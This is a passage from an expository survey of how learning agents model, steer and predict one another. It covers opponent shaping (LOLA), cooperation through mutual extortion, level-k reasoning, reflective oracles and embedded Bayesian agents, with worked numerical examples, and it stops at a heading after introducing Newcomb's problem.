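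Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the parameters of the two policies, and $V_A$ and $V_B$ the players' expected payoffs. If A is an ordinary learner, its next step is $\Delta\theta_A = \eta\, \partial V_A / \partial \theta_A$, where $\eta$ is its learning rate. This step depends on $\theta_B$, because B's policy affects which changes are good for A. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) stresses that LOLA differentiates through this dependence. B follows the gradient

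$$\frac{\partial V_B}{\partial \theta_B} + \frac{\partial V_B}{\partial \theta_A} \cdot \frac{d\,\Delta\theta_A}{d\theta_B},$$

with the derivatives of $V_B$ taken at the parameters A will have after its step. The first term is the usual one. The second is the steering term, which multiplies the effect of A's policy on B's payoff by B's influence on what A learns.

Take a simpler game in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. A cooperates with probability $x$. B cooperates with probability 0.1 after A defects and $0.1 + r$ after A cooperates, so $r$ measures how strongly B reciprocates. The average payoffs are

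$$V_A = 3(0.1 + rx) - x, \qquad V_B = 3x - (0.1 + rx).$$

If $x$ and $r$ both start at 0.2 and $\eta = 0.1$, A's next step is $0.1 \times (3r - 1) = -0.04$, so A is learning to cooperate less. For an ordinary learner in B's place, reciprocating only lowers its payoff, and its gradient for $r$ is about −0.2. With LOLA, the first term is −0.16. The steering term is $2.8 \times 0.3 = 0.84$, because each unit of A's cooperation is worth 2.8 to B and each unit of $r$ raises A's step by 0.3. The total is 0.68, so B reciprocates more. Once $r$ passes one third, A starts learning to cooperate more.

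In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, two LOLA agents playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma learned something like tit-for-tat and cooperated, while two ordinary learners defected. LOLA also had the highest average payoff in a tournament against other learning methods. The LOLA agents could read each other's parameters. When they instead had to model the other agent from its observed behaviour, they still learned to cooperate, but less reliably.

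LOLA's calculation assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner. When both agents use LOLA, this assumption is wrong, because each agent's actual learning step includes a steering term that the other left out. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped itself. LOLA agents can also move away from a point where both should have stopped learning, and earlier researchers suspected that these mistaken assumptions were the cause. Foerster and colleagues found that anticipating a LOLA opponent brought no further gain in the prisoner's dilemma, but they left open whether some other method could exploit a LOLA agent.

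### Cooperation from mutual extortion

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got learning agents to cooperate without building in any assumption about how the other agents learn. Their agents were small sequence models that played 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both agents scored 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, it scored 2 and the other scored −1.

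Each agent played half its training games against another learning agent. In the other half, it played against a fixed policy with five cooperation probabilities drawn at random, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent had to infer from the game so far which kind of opponent it faced.

Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. One was a standard form of reinforcement learning called A2C, which makes actions that turned out well more likely. The other was their own, predictive policy improvement, or PPI. A PPI agent's network predicts the whole course of a game, including the agent's own moves. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the value $\hat{Q}$ of each action, then acts according to

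$$\pi(a \mid H) \propto p(a \mid H)\, e^{\beta \hat{Q}(H,a)}.$$

Here $p(a \mid H)$ is the network's prediction of the agent's own move after history $H$. When $\beta$ is 0.01, an advantage of 15 points over another action raises an action's odds relative to that other action by only about 16%. The researchers then retrained the network on all the games so far, including the new ones, and repeated this for 30 phases. The method approximates a theory of agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict, which is described in the next section.

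The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both methods, in results averaged over ten training runs with different random seeds. To find out why, Weis and colleagues used PPI to break the process into parts.

They first trained an agent against only the fixed policies. It learned to identify its opponent during a game and switch to a best response. Its network weights did not change during the test games, so all the adaptation came from reading the history.

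They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. Because the frozen agent modelled its opponents and adapted to them, it was vulnerable to extortion. The new agent learned to reward it for cooperating while still defecting often enough to take the larger share.

Finally, they took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Each made cooperation worthwhile for the other, and each still adapted during a game, so both cooperated more as the game went on. Training then reinforced this change from one game to the next until they mostly cooperated. Two copies of Press and Dyson's fixed extortioner would do much worse because they don't adapt. They never cooperate after mutual defection, so once both have defected, they keep defecting.

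In the mixed training, these effects occur together. The fixed policies keep the agents adaptive, their adaptiveness makes extortion rewarding, and extortion between learners pushes both towards cooperation. The agents' behaviour early in this training fits this account. They tried to extort learners at the start of a game and cooperated more later, and they defected heavily against fixed policies that didn't reciprocate.

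Two further experiments removed parts of the set-up, and the agents ended in mutual defection both times:

- Weis and colleagues told each agent at the start whom it was facing, giving it the exact probabilities of any fixed policy. It no longer had to infer anything from the game.
- They took away the fixed policies, so that agents trained only against another learner and had no reason to become good at adapting to different opponents.

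The first result is more surprising, because agents with better information about their opponents did worse. The second is harder to interpret for PPI, because the researchers also changed its initial training, replacing games between fixed policies with random moves. But A2C had no initial training of this kind, and it also ended up defecting.

The A2C agents followed the same steps less steadily. Over five training runs, two A2C extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but in some runs they fell back into defection. The A2C extortioner earned about 1.25 a round from its victim, more than mutual cooperation pays, while the PPI extortioner earned about 0.9. The A2C extortioner's irregular play suggested that it had found a weakness specific to that opponent.

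The game has two players, two actions and perfectly visible moves, and the fixed opponents remembered only one round. Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models might come to cooperate in a similar way, since they also adapt to their input and train on varied material. The experiments don't test that, and they don't show how much variety among opponents is needed or whether the agents would stay cooperative with a partner trained by a different method.

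### The modeller's defences

A can protect itself by acting on its model only in part. In matching pennies, let A play its best response with weight $w$ and toss a fair coin the rest of the time. If the model says that B shows heads 70% of the time, A's prospects are these:

| Weight $w$ | A shows heads | Average payoff if the model is right | Average payoff if B always shows tails |
|---|---|---|---|
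| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 0.1 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.4 | −1 |

A weight of one quarter gains 0.1 a round if the model is right and loses 0.25 if the model is as wrong as possible. The ratio of gain to loss is the same for every weight. If those were the only two possibilities, A should give the model full weight when it has more than a 71% chance of being right, and no weight otherwise. So hedging limits A's losses and makes A harder to predict, but it doesn't raise A's average payoff in a single round.

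Suppose B keeps showing heads 70% of the time until it notices that A's share of heads is two standard deviations above one half. On average that takes about $4/w^2$ rounds, and A gains $0.4w$ in each, or $1.6/w$ in total. A therefore earns 1.6 points in 4 rounds with a weight of $w = 1$, and 6.4 points in 64 rounds with a weight of one quarter.

B can still use the trick from the start of this section against a counting A that bets with a constant weight, though B wins only $w$ a round. The trick works because A's bet switches sides whenever B's count does. A can remove this sudden switch by letting the weight grow with the lead of heads or tails in B's count. Suppose A bets on whichever side is ahead, with a weight of 0.05 for each count of the lead, up to a maximum of 1. If B moves the lead up by one and back down again, A gains 0.05 less on the way up than it loses on the way down, so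 it loses 0.05 over two rounds. However B plays, A can't lose more than 0.025 a round on average. Against a B that shows heads 70% of the time, the lead reaches 20 after about 50 rounds, and A then earns nearly the full 0.4.

Safe exploitation limits A's total loss instead. A could start with a balance of 5 points and never bet a weight larger than the balance. After each round, it adds the weight to the balance if B showed the predicted side and subtracts it if not. The balance can't go below zero, so A's expected loss over the whole match is at most 5, even if B knows the rule.

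To risk nothing, A would have to start with nothing to stake. It could then never bet on its model in ordinary matching pennies, because equilibrium play earns 0 whatever B does, so A never builds up a stake. Suppose, though, that B could also make the mistake of passing, which would give A half a point more than the game is worth. After each pass, A could stake that half point on its model and still be sure of averaging at least 0 overall.

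Against extortion, A can adopt a fixed policy of its own and leave B to adapt. Chen and Fu call such a policy unbending if the other player's best choice is to stop demanding more than an equal share. One example cooperates with probability 1 after mutual cooperation, 0.3 after A alone cooperated, 0.8 after A alone defected and 0.2 after mutual defection. It enforces $s_A - 3 = 2(s_B - 3)$. Combining this with B's own relation gives the result for each factor that B might demand:

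| Factor B demands | B's average payoff | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.40 |

B still gets more than A whenever B demands more, but B would do best by asking for a fair split. If B never adapts, though, A would have been better off giving in, since full cooperation earns A 1.91 against a factor of 3. So A needs some idea of whether B is learning.

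A should also allow for steering when it updates its beliefs. In the earlier formula for types, a good action is strong evidence of a good type only if other types would have been unlikely to take it. Suppose the committed firm has a prior of 1%. If A thinks an ordinary firm makes a high effort half the time, six high-effort rounds in a row raise the probability of commitment to 39%. If A realises that an ordinary firm with a reputation to protect would make a high effort 90% of the time, the same six rounds raise it only to 1.9%. Either way, A can expect good service for now. The difference matters when the firm is about to close, or when a single sale becomes large enough to be worth losing its reputation for.

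## When two agents model each other

To steer A's model, B has to model how A predicts. Once A realises this, A's model of B has to include B's model of A, which itself contains A's model of B. Nothing in the problem determines where this nesting should stop.

In matching pennies, one more level of reasoning can switch a player's choice between heads and tails. Suppose a level-0 player shows heads without thinking about the opponent. A player at any higher level chooses the best response to an opponent one level below.

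| Level | A shows | B shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | heads | heads |
| 1 | heads | tails |
| 2 | tails | tails |
| 3 | tails | heads |
| 4 | heads | heads |

At level 1, A shows heads to match B's habitual heads. At level 2, A expects B to switch to tails to avoid a match, so A shows tails too. At level 4, both players make their starting choices again, and the choices repeat every four levels.

Reasoning through more levels helps A only if it stops at the right level. An A one level above B wins every round, but an A three levels above B loses every round. The choices repeat every four levels, so being three levels above B is the same as being one level below.

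If each player expects the other to toss a fair coin, every reply is equally good and neither has a reason to change its policy. The equilibrium, in which both toss fair coins, only describes two policies that are best replies to each other. A still needs to know what to expect from B, which may not be following its equilibrium policy.

### Stopping after a few levels

The simplest remedy is to assume that people stop early. In a level-k model, each player has a fixed level and treats everyone else as exactly one level lower. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, instead let a player at level $k$ expect a mixture of all the lower levels. They assume that the share of people at level $k$ follows a Poisson distribution,

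$$f(k) = \frac{e^{-\tau}\tau^k}{k!},$$

where $\tau$ is the average level. A value of about 1.5 fitted data from many games.

The level-k and cognitive hierarchy models predict different guesses in the guessing game, where each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players choose at random, their average is 50, so a level-1 player guesses 33. In the level-k model, a level-2 player expects everyone else to guess 33 and so guesses 22. In the cognitive hierarchy model with $\tau = 1.5$, a level-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1, which gives an expected average of 40 and a guess of 27. In equilibrium everyone guesses 0.

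The mixture can also stop the answers from cycling as the level rises. If players in the matching pennies table expect a mixture of lower levels with $\tau = 1.5$, every B from level 1 up shows tails, and so does every A from level 2 up. Players at levels high enough to change the answer again are too rare to be worth responding to. If the average level, $\tau$, were above about 1.7, B would switch back to heads at some higher level.

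In experiments, people mostly reason one to three levels deep. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, found that first guesses averaged about 37 and clustered near 33 and 22. The winning number was therefore about 24, and a player who had reasoned all the way to 0 would have done worse than one who stopped at level 1 or 2.

Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed *The 11–20 Money Request Game* to make players' levels of reasoning easy to identify. Each of two players asks for between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. The thoughtless choice is 20, and each further level of reasoning lowers the request by 1. They found that 74% of the people they tested asked for 19, 18 or 17. In equilibrium, half of all requests would be for 15 or 16, but only 7% were.

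B's level in one game is a poor guide to B's level in another. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, found no correlation between the levels they estimated for the same people in two families of games. A can still use the typical distribution of levels as a prior for a stranger.

### Nested beliefs that learn

Level-k players don't update their beliefs about each other, but agents in an interactive POMDP do. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) introduced this model in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model of one agent acting in a world it can't fully see. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state of the world. In the interactive version, the "state" also includes a model of the other agent, with its beliefs and payoffs. A level-2 agent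 A has beliefs about the world and about a level-1 agent B, who has beliefs about the world and about a level-0 A. The level-0 agent treats everyone else's actions as noise.

After each round, A takes two steps for every candidate model of B. It first works out how likely B was to act as it did under that model, which is the usual update over types. It then works out what B may have observed and updates the model's beliefs as B would. If B sometimes misreads A's coin, A can't tell what B saw. After ten rounds, B's memory could then hold any of 1,024 records, and A may have to consider each of them. Nesting multiplies the work again, and three levels require about a thousand separate planning problems if there are ten candidate models at every level.

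Recursive Bayesian learners of the kind that Xie and colleagues used as opponents are a lighter version for repeated games. They go by the name k-ToM, after "theory of mind". A 0-ToM learner tracks how often its opponent shows heads, allowing for drift. A 1-ToM learner assumes that it faces a 0-ToM learner, estimates from play how quickly that opponent learns and how randomly it acts, and calculates what it now expects. From level 2 up, a learner doesn't know how sophisticated its opponent is, so it keeps a probability $\lambda_\kappa$ for each lower level $\kappa$ and predicts

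$$P(\text{heads}) = \sum_{\kappa=0}^{k-1} \lambda_\kappa\, p_\kappa(\text{heads}),$$

where $p_\kappa$ is the prediction for an opponent at level $\kappa$. Because the levels are probabilities, a k-ToM learner that starts with the wrong guess about a lower-level opponent can correct it.

How well people do against such learners can depend on whether they think they are facing another agent. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, had people play repeated games against k-ToM programs. Some believed they were playing another person, and others believed they were gambling, as in a casino. Against the sophisticated programs, the people who thought they were playing a person won and the others lost. A model with nested beliefs was the best fit only for the choices of the group that won.

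In a companion paper, *Theory of Mind: Did Evolution Fool Us?* (2014), the same researchers simulated populations of k-ToM learners. A high level brought less advantage than one might expect, even when there was no penalty for the extra thinking. Sophisticated learners have more to infer from the same few moves, so they can't fully exploit simpler learners. Cooperative games also favoured lower levels.

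Language models seem worse at the inference than at the recursion. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the exact update rules of recursive opponents and asked it to apply them to recorded matches. Its probabilities were within 0.001 of the correct ones at 96.3% of the 54 points tested, counting unfinished calculations as errors. Without the rules, its forecast of the opponent's next move had a squared error of 0.064. The error was 0.059 when it also reported the next level, the opponent's belief about it, but the difference could easily be chance. Larger models didn't reliably do better either. Against a 2-ToM opponent, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 4.9 points a match as seeker and 11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version lost 13.0 and 16.1.

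### A grain of truth

A k-ToM learner can't represent an opponent at its own level or above. Two learners at the same level therefore both underestimate each other. The alternative is to do without levels. Each player starts with a prior over complete policies for the other and updates it as play goes on, as in the earlier section on types. Whether two such learners come to predict each other was the question of *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993). In their simplest version they assume that:

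1. the same players repeat a game with finitely many actions for ever, and everyone sees every move;
2. each player knows its own payoffs and how much it discounts the future, though not the others' payoffs;
3. each plays a best response to its beliefs, taking the whole future into account;
4. each player's prior gives positive probability to the policies that the others actually use.

The last condition is called the grain of truth. Kalai and Lehrer prove that under these conditions the players' predictions of future play become arbitrarily accurate, and their play comes arbitrarily close to the play of an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game.

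The argument that A's predictions become accurate resembles the earlier one that bounded the number of a reputable firm's bad rounds. If A gives B's real policy a prior of $w$, then A's overall prediction gives every possible record of play at least $w$ times its true probability. Suppose A's penalty for each move is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability A gave that move. Over the infinite game, A's expected total penalty can exceed that of someone who knew B's policy by at most $-\ln w$, which is 4.6 nats for a prior of 1%. Because the total excess is finite, the expected excess per round must shrink to zero.

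The players end up close to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player responds optimally to beliefs that are correct about actual play. In two-player games, some ordinary equilibrium produces the same play, as an earlier section explained.

Under the theorem, A learns what B will do along the path they are on, but may stay wrong for ever about how B would respond to something new. The theorem therefore doesn't show that A learns B's policy. It also doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach, since that depends on the priors.

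Kalai and Lehrer give an example in which the grain of truth condition is easy to satisfy. Each player believes that the other will cooperate until some round $n$, or until somebody defects, and then defect for ever. The prior gives positive probability to every $n$ from zero to infinity, where infinity means never defecting first. The best plan against such an opponent is also one of these policies, so each player's prior gives positive probability to the other's real policy.

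### Why a longer list doesn't help

The list in that example is very restrictive. It leaves out tit-for-tat, for instance. Adding each missing policy as it turns up can go on for ever. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe this loop in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. If A's best response isn't on B's list, B can add it. This changes B's beliefs and so may change B's best response, which may not be on A's list. When A adds that policy, A's best response may change, and B's list may be out of date again. A list that works has to contain the best responses to beliefs about the policies on it.

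In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) showed that for a large class of repeated games, no beliefs meet all three of these conditions: each player can learn to predict every policy on its list of plausible policies, the lists are rich in a similar way, and each player's own list includes a best response to its beliefs.

Matching pennies shows why for deterministic policies. Suppose A follows a policy that is on the lists and best-responds to A's beliefs. Suppose B works out what A's policy does after the current history and shows the other side. B's policy is hardly more complicated than A's, since it only runs A's rule and reverses the result. If the lists are equally rich, A's list for B includes this policy. A can therefore learn to predict B, and once it does, its best response is to match B. But B always shows the opposite side from A, so the three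 properties cannot all hold.

Nachbar's theorem rules out a neutral starting point from which players who are open to a wide and even-handed range of policies are sure to learn each other's. Two learners can still reach equilibrium if their lists are narrow, as in the example with the round $n$, or if they happen to expect an equilibrium from the outset. The theorem is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's result, which assumes a grain of truth.

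### Rational players who can't learn to predict

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached a stronger conclusion by making the payoffs slightly uncertain. Their game is matching pennies with each payoff altered a little at random, once, before play begins. Each player knows only its own payoffs. The two then play indefinitely, each best-responding to its predictions.

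Suppose A wins $1 + x$ when both coins show heads, and the other payoffs stay as they were. If A expects heads from B with probability $q$, both sides are equally good only when

$$q = \frac{2}{4 + x}.$$

With $x = 0.1$ the critical value is 0.488, and with $x = -0.1$ it is 0.513. Unless A's prediction exactly equals the critical value, A strictly prefers one side and shows it with certainty. If B predicted that, B would also choose one side with certainty, and in matching pennies one of the two would then want to switch. For predictions to be stable, each player would need to behave with exactly the probability that makes the other indifferent. That probability depends on the other's payoffs, which the player has never seen, so the chance of matching it exactly is zero.

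While B tries to infer A's payoffs from A's moves, every move B makes also gives A evidence, which changes what A does next. Foster and Young prove that, whatever learning rules the players use, the predicted probability of some action differs substantially from the true one in a positive fraction of rounds.

The theorem is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's because B's payoffs can take a continuum of values. B's policy depends on its payoffs, and A's prior can't give positive probability to each of uncountably many policies. The theorem also assumes perfect rationality. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (Foster and Young, 2003) studies players who only approximately best-respond. Each player keeps one model of its opponent, occasionally tests it against the opponent's play, and picks a new one at random when the test rejects it. With suitable settings, these players are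 close to equilibrium most of the time. A little randomness in their choices removes the abrupt jump at the critical value.

And failing to predict an opponent isn't the same as losing to one, since A can still toss a coin.

### Reflective oracles

Randomness also offers a way to close the list of policies. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts with two programs that play matching pennies and can read each other's code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither ever finishes. Suppose they could predict each other perfectly in some other way. Both programs are deterministic, so each shows either heads or tails with certainty, and whichever program loses would have won by showing the other side.

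To study problems that no program can solve, computer scientists often imagine an oracle, a device that supplies the answers. The best-known oracle reveals whether an ordinary program, one that doesn't consult the oracle, will ever halt. It doesn't help A and B predict each other, because both would be programs that consult it.

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. Each query is whether a program $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than a number $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

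That last clause prevents contradictions. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability above one half, and then do the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. The oracle therefore has to answer yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the threshold at which a random answer is allowed.

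The contrarian box from an earlier section made every announced prediction wrong because its behaviour jumped at one half. Here the oracle can give any mixture of answers at one half, which smooths out the jump.

Fallenstein and colleagues let each player in a game choose between two actions by asking the oracle a single question: is action 1 better for me than action 0? To put this in the form of a query, they build a program that outputs 1 with probability

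$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2},$$

where $u(1)$ and $u(0)$ are the player's expected payoffs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. Let action 1 be heads, and let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that A and B show heads. A scores 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so its program outputs 1 with probability $q$. B scores 1 for a mismatch, so its program outputs 1 with probability $1 - p$.

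If $q$ were above one half, the oracle's answer would make A show heads, and $p$ would be 1. B's program would then output 1 with probability 0, so the oracle's answer would make B show tails, and $q$ would be 0, which is a contradiction. A $q$ below one half also leads to a contradiction, as does any $p$ other than one half. So both must show heads half the time.

This works for any such game. The players' choices form an equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their queries consistently, and for every equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that produces it. So if A and B want to meet and could do so at either a café or a park, the oracle determines which. Players who share an oracle have therefore, in effect, solved part of their coordination problem before the game begins.

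### A list that contains its own best responses

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) used this construction in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. Their list contains every policy that a program with access to a reflective oracle can carry out, including all ordinary computable policies. It also contains the best response to any reasonable prior over the list, because a program can use the oracle to calculate it. Two players who start with such priors therefore both have a grain of truth.

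This list also includes the B that defeated a rich list in Nachbar's argument. B asks the oracle what A will do and reverses the answer. But the oracle randomises when a definite answer would contradict itself, so B can't be sure of doing the opposite of A.

When the players don't know the rules or rewards, a grain of truth isn't enough. A Bayesian player may never try the action that would correct a false belief, like the central bank that never lowered inflation. Leike and colleagues proved that players converge to approximate equilibrium in any unknown computable environment if they use Thompson sampling. Such a player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again, so it eventually tries actions that a cautious player would avoid.

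Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) developed the approach in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They recovered Kalai and Lehrer's convergence result for known repeated games and extended the construction to players that predict their own future moves instead of planning them.

No program can implement a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues showed that some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. But the program can't tell when it has settled, and nothing limits how long it takes. This proves that mutual prediction over a wide range of policies is logically consistent, but it doesn't provide a procedure that two real agents could use with only a few seconds to decide.

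### Agents that predict themselves

In all these theories, A has beliefs about B and the world but not about its own policy, which it treats as a free choice. Meulemans and colleagues drop this separation. Their "embedded Bayesian agents" assign probabilities to whole universes. A universe $\lambda$ specifies how A acts and how everything else, including B, responds, so A uses a single model to predict its own moves and B's.

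Such an agent updates on its own action. If $w(\lambda \mid H)$ is the probability of a universe after history $H$, and A now considers action $a$, then

$$w(\lambda \mid H, a) \propto w(\lambda \mid H)\,\lambda(a \mid H), \qquad \rho(b \mid H, a) = \sum_\lambda w(\lambda \mid H, a)\,\lambda(b \mid H),$$

where $\rho$ is A's prediction of B's simultaneous move. Within each universe, B's move doesn't depend on A's. It depends on A's move in the prediction, because that move is a clue to which universe A is in.

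An earlier section described a similar update as a mistake, because A's model had learned from experts who knew their partners, and A treated its own uninformed move as if an expert had made it. The link that Meulemans and colleagues consider does hold for A. Two agents may share a design or have found the same solution to the same problem, so whatever leads A to an action probably leads B to it too.

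They illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents care only about the present round. Each gives a prior probability $\alpha$ to the hypothesis that the other is an exact copy of itself, and the remaining probability to the hypothesis that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same list as its own. The two agents are in fact identical, but they don't know it.

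Let $s$ be the current probability of the copy hypothesis. If the other is a copy, cooperating goes with a payoff of 2 and defecting with 1. If it isn't, defecting pays 1 more. Cooperating therefore looks better by

$$s \times 1 - (1 - s) \times 1 = 2s - 1,$$

and the agent cooperates once it thinks a copy more likely than not. Each round in which the two make the same move raises $s$, because copies always match and independent policies match only by chance.

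Say that $\alpha = 0.1$, that 5% of the policies on the list always defect against a defector, and that half of the others still defecting give up each round. The agents' beliefs then develop like this:

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Share of policies that would have defected throughout | Probability that the other is a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.288 | 0.28 |
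| 3 | 0.169 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.109 | 0.504 |

They defect four times and then cooperate forever. If $\alpha$ were below about 4.8%, they would never start cooperating, because the stubborn 5% would remain a plausible explanation of the record and $s$ would never reach one half.

But if somebody intervened to change A's move in any round, B's move in that round would stay the same, and A would gain exactly 1 by defecting. Meulemans and colleagues deliberately use evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it indicates as well as what it causes. They chose it because it allows ways of reaching cooperation that causal reasoning rules out, and because it matches how current sequence models work, since these estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. The next section discusses whether using it is rational.

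Similarity between agents can improve prediction whether or not one accepts the decision rule. Suppose A and B follow the same policy, which has a prior of 0.01. If A treats their policies as independent, the pair has a prior of 0.0001, and the limit on A's total prediction error is 9.2 nats. If A instead assigns a 10% chance to B being a copy of it, the pair's prior rises to 0.00109 and the limit falls to 6.8 nats. If they follow different policies, each with a prior of 0.01, assigning that chance raises the limit slightly, from 9.2 to 9.3 nats. These are upper limits, and Meulemans and colleagues point out that A's actual errors can be the same whether or not it treats the policies as linked.

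So a lot depends on $\alpha$. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a large value on grounds of simplicity, since a world with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that a prior which favours shorter programs always links an agent's policy to its environment to some degree. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and the theorem shows only that some pairs of policy and environment are linked arbitrarily strongly. It doesn't show this for A and any particular B.

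### Embedded equilibria

Ordinary equilibrium is the wrong test of stability for agents that reason this way, because it assumes that B's policy would stay the same if A deviated. Meulemans and colleagues define two replacements.

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent best-responds to its own beliefs about the universe, and those beliefs agree with actual play. Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma can be such an equilibrium. Suppose A believes that both will cooperate with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and both will defect with probability $\varepsilon$. In the limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, A is certain that both will cooperate, but it still believes that its own defection would indicate that B had defected too. Cooperating is therefore A's best response, and nothing in actual play contradicts this belief.

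In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also share a standard for judging deviations, which is a commonly known probability distribution over the universes that are possible given how the agents are related, for instance as copies of one program. Every ordinary equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium under a standard in which the agents are unrelated, and mutual cooperation is one under a standard in which they are copies. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective equilibrium, but some subjective equilibria produce play that no embedded equilibrium does. In Kalai and Lehrer's setting, by contrast, shared and private beliefs lead to the same possible patterns of play.

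The convergence theorem for repeated games follows theirs closely. The agents see every move, know their own payoffs and best-respond in the evidential sense. Their priors contain a grain of truth, which here means they give positive probability to the actual universe, including the agent itself. The agents also need what Meulemans and colleagues call a grain of uncertainty: each must give some probability to every possible history and action of its own, because otherwise it has no defined belief about what an action it never takes would indicate. Under these conditions, play eventually forms an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. If all the agents also start with the same prior, play comes close to an embedded equilibrium.

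Much less follows when agents must learn their rewards or can't see everything. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in such settings any set of deterministic policies, however bad, is a subjective embedded equilibrium under some beliefs. For example, an agent convinced that any change would be catastrophic never makes one. The same is true of ordinary subjective equilibria, so predicting oneself neither causes the problem nor solves it.

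In these wider settings, an observer also can't tell from an agent's behaviour which kind of reasoning it uses. Meulemans and colleagues construct an ordinary agent that doesn't model itself but gives some probability to an environment that copies its moves. This agent comes to cooperate under the same condition on $\alpha$ as the embedded agent. It falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other agent's, while the embedded agent believes only that the two are correlated.

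Meulemans and colleagues offer two ways to secure the grain of truth. They adapt reflective oracles to whole universes, and they propose an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. The inductor's oracle answers questions about a single predictor's forecasts, and that predictor averages over programs that may consult the same oracle. Reflective oracles may assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never finish, which the inductor avoids. However, all the agents must share one prior and may ask only a limited number of questions per move, so they can plan only approximately.

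An agent that predicts its own behaviour can plan by looking one step ahead and using its self-model to predict what it will do after that. As the self-model learns that the agent always takes the better-looking step, its predictions come to include that improvement, so looking one step ahead amounts to looking two steps ahead. Some researchers had conjectured that this process would lead to full long-range planning under nearly all reasonable priors. Meulemans and colleagues found a counterexample with a simplicity prior, in which an agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead never reaches the best response. Agents that keep lengthening their horizon avoid this failure.

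Weis and colleagues' PPI agents, which learned to predict both their own moves and their opponents', are a small working approximation of this design. They came to cooperate, but the experiments showed that this came from adaptation and mutual extortion over many rounds. The results therefore don't test whether agents cooperate because they take their own choices as evidence about a similar partner.

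## Predicting an agent from its decision procedure

A can also predict B without having watched it act. If B is a computer program, A can read its code or run a copy of it. If A and B are alike, A can ask what it would do in B's place. These predictions come from the procedure that produces B's behaviour, so they can cover situations B has never been in, including those where a model built only from its past behaviour fails.

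They also link the prediction to B's choice in an unusual way. The embedded agents in the last section relied on such a link when each treated its own move as evidence about a possible copy. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about whether reasoning this way is rational.

### Newcomb's problem

The argument began with Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. B faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds \$1,000 and an opaque one that holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. B can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A has already predicted B's choice, and put the \$1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that B would take that box alone. A's predictions are right 99% of the time.

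If B treats its own choice as evidence about the prediction, its expected winnings are

$$\begin{aligned} \text{one box:}&\quad 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000, \\ \text{both boxes:}&\quad 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 11{,}000. \end{aligned}$$

But when the agent chooses, the money is already either in the opaque box or not. If $m$ is the probability that it is there, taking only the opaque box has an expected value of \$$1{,}000{,}000m$ and taking both boxes has an expected value of \$$(1{,}000{,}000m + 1{,}000)$, so taking both is better by \$1,000 whatever $m$ is.

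These two calculations disagree as long as A is right more than 50.05% of the time, because the first then favours taking a single box.

### Changing the act and changing the policy

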